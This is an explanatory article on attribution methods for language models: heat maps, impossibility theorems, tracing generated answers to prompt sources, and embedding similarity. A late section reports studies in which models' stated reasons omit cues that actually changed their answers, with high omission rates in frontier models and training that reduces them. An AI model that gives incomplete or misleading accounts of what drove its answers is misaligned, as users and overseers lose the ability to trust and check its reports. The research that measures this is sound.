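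Later work disputed how much the tests prove. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some failures may be artifacts of the tasks. If the object is the only thing in an image, even a random network can respond mainly to the object, and an attribution that still highlights it may be correct. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that randomising the upper layers tends to leave some of the network's structure in place. Strongly active parts of the lower layers probably still have a large effect on the output, so a faithful attribution should change only to a limited extent. They also showed that uninformative noise scores well when dissimilarity counts as success, because two maps of noise don't resemble each other.

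Comparing a method's heat maps for a trained model and a fully randomised one is useful for rejecting methods but not for ranking them. If the heat maps are nearly the same but the models respond differently to the input, the heat maps can't explain that difference. If the heat maps differ, the method depends on the weights in some way, but it may still highlight the wrong words.

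## What can no word score tell us?

A word score may not answer the user's question, even if it has no estimation error and is measured from a sensible baseline. People often use a heat map to predict what the model would do with a slightly different text, for example if a reviewer had written "pretty" instead of "gorgeous". A proof shows that integrated gradients and Shapley values can't support such predictions in general.

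### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Two models, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − 3*x*², each take a single number as input. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| *x* | *f*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.77 |

The outputs of *f* and *g* both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this difference, so the only input scores 1 under either model. However, increasing the input slightly, to 1.1, raises *f* and lowers *g*. The score correctly gives the effect of moving the input back to 0, but it doesn't show whether a small change would raise or lower the output.

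### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen with almost any pair of behaviours. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual version of Shapley values, which draws replacements without regard to context, meet both conditions.

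The theorems also assume that the input can vary over an interval around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that interval. They further assume that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and gives the input that number as its score. The proof constructs the model:

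1. Choose the behaviour near the input. For example, let the output be 2 − *x* between 0.8 and 1.2, so that it falls as *x* rises and equals 1 at *x* = 1.
2. Choose the score, say 1. By completeness, the output at the baseline must be the output at the input minus the score, which is 1 − 1 = 0.
3. Connect the two with a straight line, here from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.2 at *x* = 0.8.

For a score of 5, the line would start at −4 instead. A model with many inputs can be a sum of such functions, and by linearity, each input keeps the score chosen for it.

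Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to decide whether the output rises or falls near the input. Any rule the user follows gives the answer "rises" with some probability *p*, so the user is right with probability *p* about a rising model and 1 − *p* about a falling one. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin.

For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't show that an input has no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers who, in a 2021 study of cancer trials, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall result.

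These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but training might rarely produce the models for which the scores fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages across models. For the models *ax*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with a baseline distribution in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 0.64, the score is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. When *a* = 1, the score is −0.64 even though the output is rising. If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. For a wider family of such models, they prove that the probability of a wrong sign is always at least a quarter.

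They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes to single features. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. This is fair evidence that the problem affects trained networks, though none of them were language models.

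### What the theorems leave standing

If deleting "gorgeous" lowers the logit of "positive" by 1.0, that result holds for that deletion in that text. Removing the word another way may give a different number, which holds for that method. The theorems only rule out using a score to infer the effects of changes that nobody has measured.

They also don't apply to methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can fail at this task because they depend on a distant baseline. But the change may have to be very small. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider functions that are almost linear but may have tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at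 a point then depends on the ripple and can't be used to infer the overall trend.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set, where complexity is the set's ability to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, but informative if we also know that its slopes and curvature are small. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. These results are for tabular data. The standard concerns what an explanation reveals about the model on other inputs, so an uninformative score can still give the exact effect of removing one word.

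Another way round the theorems is to run the model more often. Suppose that the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the input. This assumption doesn't rescue complete and linear methods, but it makes direct testing reliable. To find out whether the output reacts to changes of up to δ in one input, one can try *n* random changes. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in that range, the chance of detecting it is

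1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several inputs vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

### From continuous inputs to words

The proof depends on being able to change the function between the baseline and the input. This isn't possible if a word can only be present or absent. In a model that only adds up the effects of its words, a complete and linear score then equals the effect of removing the word, so the proof fails.

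However, interactions between words can have a similar result. In the table below, model A is the earlier "not good" example, and model B is an invented model without interactions.

| Words present | Logit in model A | Logit in model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In both models, the Shapley values are +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not". But removing "good" from the full text raises the logit by 1.0 in model A and lowers it by 0.5 in model B. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't tell which will happen, but can find out by running the model once more on "not" alone.

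Replacing a word is closer to the setting of the original theorems, because a position in a text can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues remark, without writing out the proof, that their results would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A model that adds up the effects of its words illustrates why. If the baseline is a mask token, the score of "gorgeous" depends only on the model's responses to "gorgeous" and to the mask token, so "pretty" could have any effect at all. Integrated gradients uses embeddings as inputs, which are continuous, so the theorems apply directly. But they then concern small changes to a vector, most of which don't produce another word's embedding.

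A trained language model probably treats "pretty" and "gorgeous" alike, since training tends to give similar words similar embeddings, but we can't infer this from the score. It is easier to make a particular edit and run the model again than to predict the edit's effect.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

When a review contains two interchangeable words of praise, either one is enough to explain the verdict. This ambiguity is much greater for explanations of how a network works inside. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation meets the usual standards. They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". A complete explanation has to specify the algorithm and the neurons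 that carry out each step.

They first examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every part separately. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each allowed an average of 535.8 interpretations of what its neurons did. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. A place counted as a match only if changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

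As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

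Word scores that depend only on outputs can't show which algorithm a network uses, because any two algorithms with the same outputs get the same scores. For XOR with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, both Shapley values are 0 whichever algorithm the network uses. An engineer who wants to repair the mechanism needs to know which algorithm it is, but an editor can decide which words to change without knowing.

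### Equally accurate models

If every review in a collection ended with a rating that matched the prose, one classifier might learn to use only the rating and another only the adjectives, and both would always be right. A faithful attribution would highlight "3 out of 10" for the first and "dreadful" for the second. Each attribution would be correct for its model, but neither would show which words are needed to judge a review.

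Madsen and colleagues call this explanatory multiplicity, and note that the instability carries over to anything people do based on an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a paper on correlated features, gives a short proof of a related limit. It starts from the fact that equally good models can disagree about which features matter more. If two such models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. An auditor who approves a model based on its heat maps therefore has to check them again after retraining, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

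Real language models agree considerably on how much each token influences the output. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares estimates of this influence in 16 models from six families, using 100 documents. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.63 for the length of the gradient, 0.63 for sensitivity to substituting the token, and 0.48 for input times gradient. The baseline correlation, between maps of different documents, was about 0.03. The models agree far more than chance would produce, but any two still rank many tokens differently. Models from six families are unlikely to be equally accurate, so the figures don't show how much disagreement would remain if they were.

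How different two models look also depends on the attribution method. For two example sentences in *DMDIntel* (2026), scores from integrated gradients and a method based on principal components differed more between a Llama model and a Qwen model than scores from the other methods did. Two sentences are too few to tell which methods exaggerate the difference and which hide it.

### Disagreement between methods

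Attribution methods often disagree about the same output of the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreement. They then measured the disagreement among six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. Their text model was a recurrent network that sorted news by topic.

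One study took the 11 words that each method scored highest, about a quarter of an average text, and compared these lists for each pair of methods. Feature agreement is the share of words that appear in both lists, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. Feature agreement between plain gradients and input times gradient was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random lists. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

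Rank agreement is a harsh measure, however. If one method ranks "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in that order and another moves "gorgeous" to third place, their rank agreement is 0 even though they list the same words. Correlations over all the words of a text are more informative. They were 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others. The methods therefore agree in part, but not closely enough to be interchangeable.

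One reply is that the methods measure different things. Of Krishna and colleagues' 25 interviewees, 24 accepted that the numbers from different methods aren't comparable, but many still expected the methods to agree on the top words, their order and their signs. Even the signs can differ when both scores are correct. In the "not good" example, "good" scores −1.0 with leave-one-out and +0.5 as a Shapley value.

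Methods for training data attribution show a similar pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of them and finds close agreement within types, such as methods that compare gradients or methods that compare wording, but not between types. The paper's explanation is that each type defines similarity differently.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that every disagreement is harmless. One method may approximate its target badly, as input times gradient does when the output is saturated. Users also seldom choose a method by the question it answers. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about how to resolve disagreements either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent had no answer. If two heat maps disagree about whether deleting "witty" would change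 the label, the user can delete the word and rerun the model to check.

Explanation methods can also agree and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more, and it lets developers adjust how much they disagree. Two matching heat maps may therefore reflect that training choice, so a user still has to test them against the model's behaviour.

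## How is a whole generated answer traced back to the prompt?

A chatbot's answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and the model predicts each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the end of an answer by changing an earlier part of it.

Suppose the prompt is "A ticket costs £6. Ana buys 3 tickets. She pays with £20. How much change does she get?" The model writes "The tickets cost £18. The change is £2." The 3 matters for the final answer mainly because the model used it to work out the 18. A method that measures only the direct link between "3" and "2" will miss most of the 3's effect.

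### Keeping the response fixed or rewriting it

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(response) = Σ log P(token *t*, given the prompt and the response before *t*).

Most methods for whole responses remove part of the prompt, keep the response fixed, and measure how far this sum falls. This takes little computation because the model scores the existing text in a single run, without generating new text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores a fixed response, but treats the removed prompt token as unknown instead of replacing it. That takes extra calculation, since language models only give probabilities for the next token when all the earlier ones are known.

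The effect on the final answer can look very different if the model rewrites the steps before it, as these invented figures show.

| Prompt | Chance of writing "18" | Chance of "2" after "18" | Chance of "2" after another number | Overall chance of "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Without the "3" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With "18" already in place, removing the 3 lowers the probability of "2" only from 0.95 to 0.90. If the model writes a new response instead, removing the 3 lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.14. Scoring the whole fixed response does show that the 3 matters, because the log-probability of "18" falls by 2.2, but it counts this as an effect on "18" rather than on the answer.

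Someone who asks whether an answer depended on a word usually wants to know how the model would respond without it. Testing this requires generating several new responses for each removal and having a way to judge whether differently worded answers agree. Several methods therefore try to estimate the indirect effects from a single response.

### The table of influences

One can apply any attribution method for single predictions to each output token in turn and collect the scores in a table. It has one row for each output token and one column for each earlier token, whether from the prompt or from the response. This is part of such a table for the ticket problem, again with invented scores:

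| Output token | "6" | "3" | "20" | "18" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| "2" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Researchers usually read only the prompt columns and add up the rows for the part of the response they want to explain. For the answer "2", this gives 0.4 to "20", 0.1 to "3" and nothing to "6", and it discards the 0.5 in the last column. A user would conclude that the ticket price had no effect on the change.

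The missing influence is in the row for "18". The "3" has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer. It also has an influence of 0.8 on "18", which has an influence of 0.5 on the answer, so the indirect path adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the total for "3" is 0.5. In the same way, "6" gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and "20" keeps its 0.4.

Few people could trace a real response by eye, because the table for a 200-token answer to a 300-token prompt has almost 80,000 cells. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, asked 18 computer science students to rate a web application that displays such a table as a heat map. The students gave its ease of use a median rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study. The application also uses a second model to describe the heat map in words, and Eidt and Feldhus report that 87% to 92% of the claims in these descriptions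 match the heat map. They call this measure "faithfulness", but it doesn't test whether the heat map matches the model.

### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* automates the calculation with a method called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It treats the table as a graph, in which each prompt or response token is a point and each score is the weight of an arrow from an earlier token to a later one:

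1. Run an existing attribution method for each output token, with all the earlier text as input.
2. Replace negative scores with 0, then divide each row by its sum so that it adds up to 1.
3. For each prompt token, multiply the weights along every path to the output, and add up the paths.

If *A* is the matrix of weights, *A* itself contains the direct influences, *A*² the paths through one generated token, *A*³ those through two, and so on. The total is

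*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series ends because text can only influence what comes after it. In practice, CAGE usually works with whole sentences to reduce the number of rows.

The prompt's scores for any output token add up to 1, so they are shares of influence rather than amounts. If the model had memorised an answer and hardly used the prompt, CAGE's scores for the prompt would still add up to 1, so a user can't tell from them whether this has happened.

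Setting negative scores to 0 also loses information. Suppose a prompt sentence makes a step in the response less likely, with a score of −0.5, and that step makes the answer less likely, with a score of −0.6. The path should count in favour of the answer, at +0.3, but CAGE drops it. The researchers accept this loss because signed values can grow, switch sign and cancel as the method multiplies them along paths. They report that results were substantially worse when they allowed negative scores or rows that did not add up to 1.

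CAGE was tested with five underlying attribution methods: replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, two other removal methods, integrated gradients, and integrated gradients multiplied by attention. Each test compared CAGE with the usual sum over the prompt columns. The main test used 500 examples from the datasets MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and Facts, where the model has to repeat some of the claims in its prompt. The measures were two versions of the area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better.

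CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with an average improvement of 11%. The gains varied a lot. Qwen's area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 with sentence replacement on MorehopQA, but only from 0.185 to 0.184 with another removal method on Facts. The second drop is too small to count as an improvement without a significance test. CAGE also scored better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, which covered four models, with an average gain of 16%. The comparisons overlap, but the larger gains are good evidence that indirect influence matters for such tasks.

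For the arithmetic problems, the researchers also added irrelevant sentences to the prompt and measured how evenly each method covered the relevant ones. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share. In the ticket problem, three sentences contain numbers, so an equal share is 0.33 and the accepted range is 0.17 to 0.5. CAGE's scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 cover two of the three sentences. The prompt columns alone give 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which cover one.

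CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. However, this test measures plausibility, since it assumes that a model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need. Most of the gain came from the removal methods. CAGE had slightly lower coverage with integrated gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models.

### Signed scores for a fixed response

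*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores by explaining a different target, the log-probability of the whole fixed response. It runs the model on the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every prompt token under study. It then divides the difference between the two log-probabilities among those tokens.

To do this, the method works backwards through the network like backpropagation, but replaces each gradient with the slope of the line between the two runs. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0. The line from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives the correct total of 1.

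Attention needs a rule for products, because both the weights and the values change between the runs. If a weight falls from 0.8 in the original run to 0.5 in the masked one, and the value it multiplies falls from 3 to 1, their product falls from 2.4 to 0.5, a difference of 1.9. The method multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, so it attributes 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 to the value and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the weight. Since the parts always add up to the full difference, users can sum token scores to get the score of a sentence or document.

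With Qwen3-8B, the method had the smallest area under the deletion curve on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. FlashTrace, which according to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows influence through generated tokens for a limited number of steps, had the smallest area on the other three. Liang and colleagues also hid facts among distracting text and asked the model to retrieve them. Their method recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden evidence than FlashTrace. This result is stronger evidence than agreement with human annotators, because the model could hardly have learned the hidden values anywhere else. They did not compare their method with CAGE.

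These scores explain why the model was likely to produce this particular response, including its reasoning. They don't show what the model would have answered after different reasoning. As with Shapley values, a word's score may differ from the effect of removing only that word.

### Sentences and documents as sources

With a long prompt, users often want to know which sentence or document a statement came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between sources that caused the model to make a statement and sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it. A search for supporting text would miss that sentence, which is the one a developer needs to see.

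ContextCite uses a linear surrogate similar to LIME's to look for the context sentences that caused a response. It repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences from the context, with every set equally likely, and records the probability *p* of the original response. It then fits a linear model to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of *p*, because a linear model of *p* could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Like LIME, it uses the lasso to keep only a few coefficients, which are the sentences' scores.

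Keeping only a few sentences relies on a pattern that Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed in summaries and answers to questions. Even in long contexts, only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered contexts were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 altered contexts. Two sentences had nearly all the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, which is the ideal case for a linear surrogate. Two documents that stated the same fact would share the credit, as redundant words do. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead studies how many runs it takes to approximate every leave-one-out score with a guarantee, assuming stability.

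Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined two measures for such scores, both of which are better when higher:

- The top-*k* log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the *k* highest-scoring sources. It is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about random deletions. For each altered context, the tester adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response.

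Leave-one-out gives the best possible result on the first measure when *k* = 1, because it measures that quantity directly. The LDS favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of random deletions that the LDS uses. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that both measures concern contributions to the original response, so neither tests what a rewritten response would contain.

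To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite keeps everything before the statement fixed. In the ticket problem, it would therefore find that "Ana buys 3 tickets" had a large effect on "The tickets cost £18" but hardly any on "The change is £2". To capture this indirect influence, *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back to earlier parts of a conversation, then traces those parts back in turn. It tested ContextCite with and without this procedure on conversations with AI agents. For all four models, the procedure improved every measure of how well the links found matched a reference graph. Following indirect influence can therefore also improve methods other than CAGE and those that use attention scores.

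### Shapley values for a substitute model

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that sentences are too coarse a unit when a user wants the source of one date or name. Their method scores how much each token of the context contributes to one token of the response. Computing Shapley values for the language model itself would take far too many runs, so they compute them for a simpler predictor.

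The method stores every token in the context together with an embedding of the text that precedes it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the response so far. These neighbours predict the next token by a vote weighted by similarity. The prediction succeeds if the neighbours that match the response token have at least as much total weight as the others. Because this predictor is simple, an algorithm can calculate the exact Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

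Suppose the response contains "1998", and its two neighbours are "1998", with a weight of 0.5, and "2004", with a weight of 0.6. The vote succeeds with "1998" alone and fails with "2004" alone or with both. The Shapley values are therefore +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0 because the vote with both neighbours fails. These values are exact for the vote, but the vote doesn't reproduce the "1998" that the language model wrote.

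The rule also limits positive scores to context tokens that are identical to the response token. In the ticket problem, no context token matches the answer "2", so the numbers from which the model calculated it can't get positive scores. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two benchmarks of token-level attribution. These gains make the method promising for finding where a quoted figure appears in a source, but they aren't evidence of how the language model produced the figure.

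### Attribution without probabilities

ContextCite needs the probability of a given response, which many commercial systems don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes ESCI, a method that needs only the text of prompts and responses. ESCI trains a small network to give each pair of prompt and response a number called an energy, which should be low if the two belong together. The training data include real pairs from the language model and mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt with part of the response to another.

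A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response. Its training minimises

energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(other sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many sentences.

Training ESCI takes about 20,000 queries to the language model, but explaining a response afterwards takes none. The researchers' version of LIME uses up to 1,000 queries for each prompt, so at that maximum ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. The drawback is that ESCI learns which sentences usually go together, without removing a sentence from the prompt to see what happens. The researchers describe it as observational rather than causal.

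They evaluated it with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but scored both in the opposite direction from *ERASER*. They asked the model for one response from only the selected sentences and another from only the remaining ones, then measured how well each preserved the target sentence. Sufficiency, the score for the first response, should be high, and comprehensiveness, the score for the second, should be low. The difference, sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, should be as large as possible.

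The table shows this gap for biographies that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 wrote from lists of facts. The columns are three measures of whether the target survived: whether the new text implies it, how similar the closest new sentence is to it, and the probability the model assigns to the original sentence.

| Method | Implication (Llama / Gemma) | Similarity (Llama / Gemma) | Likelihood (Llama / Gemma) |
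|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| LIME, text only | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Matching words | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| The model's own scores | 0.07 / 0.29 | −0.10 / −0.07 | −0.15 / 0.01 |
| Random sentences | −0.24 / −0.28 | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.18 / −0.13 |

ESCI did much better than random selection, so it had learned something useful. But LIME did better than ESCI on all three measures, and simply matching words between the facts and the biography did far better than ESCI on two. The researchers prefer the implication measure because the other two reward copied wording. Even on that measure, the claim that ESCI beats the models' own explanations holds for Llama but not for Gemma.

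### Can the model report what it used?

Asking the model what influenced its answer is the simplest method, but its explanation is also generated text and may be plausible without being faithful. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning omitted cues that had changed their answers. Andreas Madsen and colleagues tested models' self-explanations in 2024 by removing the parts of the input that the models had named. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues also found omissions in newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Richard Young reported in 2026 that such models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which are all that many users see.

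Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October, studied reports in the final answer. They gave models short factual questions together with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is X". The models had to end with a line that named any information their answer depended on, or "none". To find out whether the information had really mattered, the researchers asked each question four more times without it:

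- The information counted as influential if the model had given the suggested answer, and at most one of the four new answers matched it.
- It counted as non-influential if the model had not given the suggested answer, or if at least three of the four new answers matched it.
- If exactly two matched, the researchers left the case out.

Unlike a test on a fixed response, this procedure has the model redo its reasoning, so it includes indirect effects. But four answers are a small sample. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present and half the time when it is absent. The case then has a 31% chance each of being labeled influential or non-influential, and a 38% chance of being left out. The labels are reliable only where the suggestion makes a large difference or hardly any.

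The omission rate is the share of influential cases in which the model does not name the information, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential cases in which it does. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two rates, so a model that always reports "none" scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

None of the eleven frontier models scored above 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Nine had omission rates of 69% to 99%, including Claude Opus 5.5 with 90% and GPT-6.1-sol with 83%. GPT-5 mini's rate was only 29%, but it credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers, so the omission rates are based on 126 to 396 cases per model in which the suggestion did change the answer.

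### Training on counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to report more accurately, using a procedure called CREDIT. They collected the models' own responses, determined influence from the four additional answers, and corrected the closing line, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned each model on the corrected responses. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. The table shows the results for user suggestions on new questions.

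| Model | Omission rate, before → after | False-attribution rate, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Several comparisons suggest that the counterfactual labels caused the improvement. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy was still 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, so learning the format of the closing line was not enough. It was 0.51 when the untrained model was told to name only information that had changed its answer. Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning, but it stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

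The overall figures understate how hard the task is. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Cases are harder when the answer agrees with the suggestion, since the model might have given that answer anyway. On these cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82. These gains are smaller than the overall ones, but they are better evidence that the models learned to report whether an answer depended on the suggestion, not just whether it agreed with it.

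The improvement carried over to some new settings:

| Setting, for Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the question's metadata | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Answer key in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Longer passages that argue for a wrong answer | 0.66 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Two conflicting pieces of information | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The training included none of these settings, although it did include another kind of retrieved passage. The gain for metadata shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 when the researchers reworded the template, so part of the gain depended on the wording. With two conflicting pieces, the Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it had been influential. Narrow training could also lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training on user suggestions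 alone, because the model had learned to name either a suggestion or nothing.

An accurate report doesn't show that the model can inspect its own processing. The model may have learned to predict, from the question and the type of information, when its answers tend to change. This explanation fits the finding that when the models drafted the closing line in their reasoning, as they often did, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of cases after training, up from 2%. Zhou and colleagues make no claim about introspection, and say that establishing it would require cases where the model couldn't make such a prediction from external information.

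The reports also identify whole pieces of information rather than the words in them. The experiments cover only questions with short answers, and even in the trained Qwen3-8B, about one report in six was wrong. When much depends on the answer, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the report by rerunning the model without each piece of information in turn.

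## Which words make two texts similar to an embedding model?

For an embedding model, the quantity to explain is usually the similarity between two texts, such as a search query and a document. Each word's effect on that similarity depends on what the other text contains.

### From tokens to a similarity score

A sentence encoder pools the final hidden states of a text's tokens into one vector. Some encoders take a plain average (mean pooling), some take a weighted average with learned weights, and others use only the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text.

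The choice of model and pooling method can greatly affect how well similarity scores match human judgment. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) compared several models with human ratings of sentence pairs from the standard STS benchmark. For BERT without further training, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.20 using the special token and 0.47 using mean pooling. For SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences, it was 0.85.

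These encoders process the two texts separately, so a search engine can store its document vectors in advance. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose an encoder represents a text by adding up a fixed vector for each word. In "cheap flight", "cheap" is (0, 1) and "flight" is (2, 0), so the text's vector is (2, 1). In "low fare", "low" is (0, 1) and "fare" is (1, 1), so the text's vector is (1, 2). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Averaging the word vectors instead of adding them would give the same cosine.

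Each text's vector is a sum of word vectors, so the dot product is also a sum, with one term for every pairing of a word in the first text with a word in the second. "Flight" and "fare" contribute 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, or 0.4 after division by 5.

| | "low" | "fare" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "flight" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

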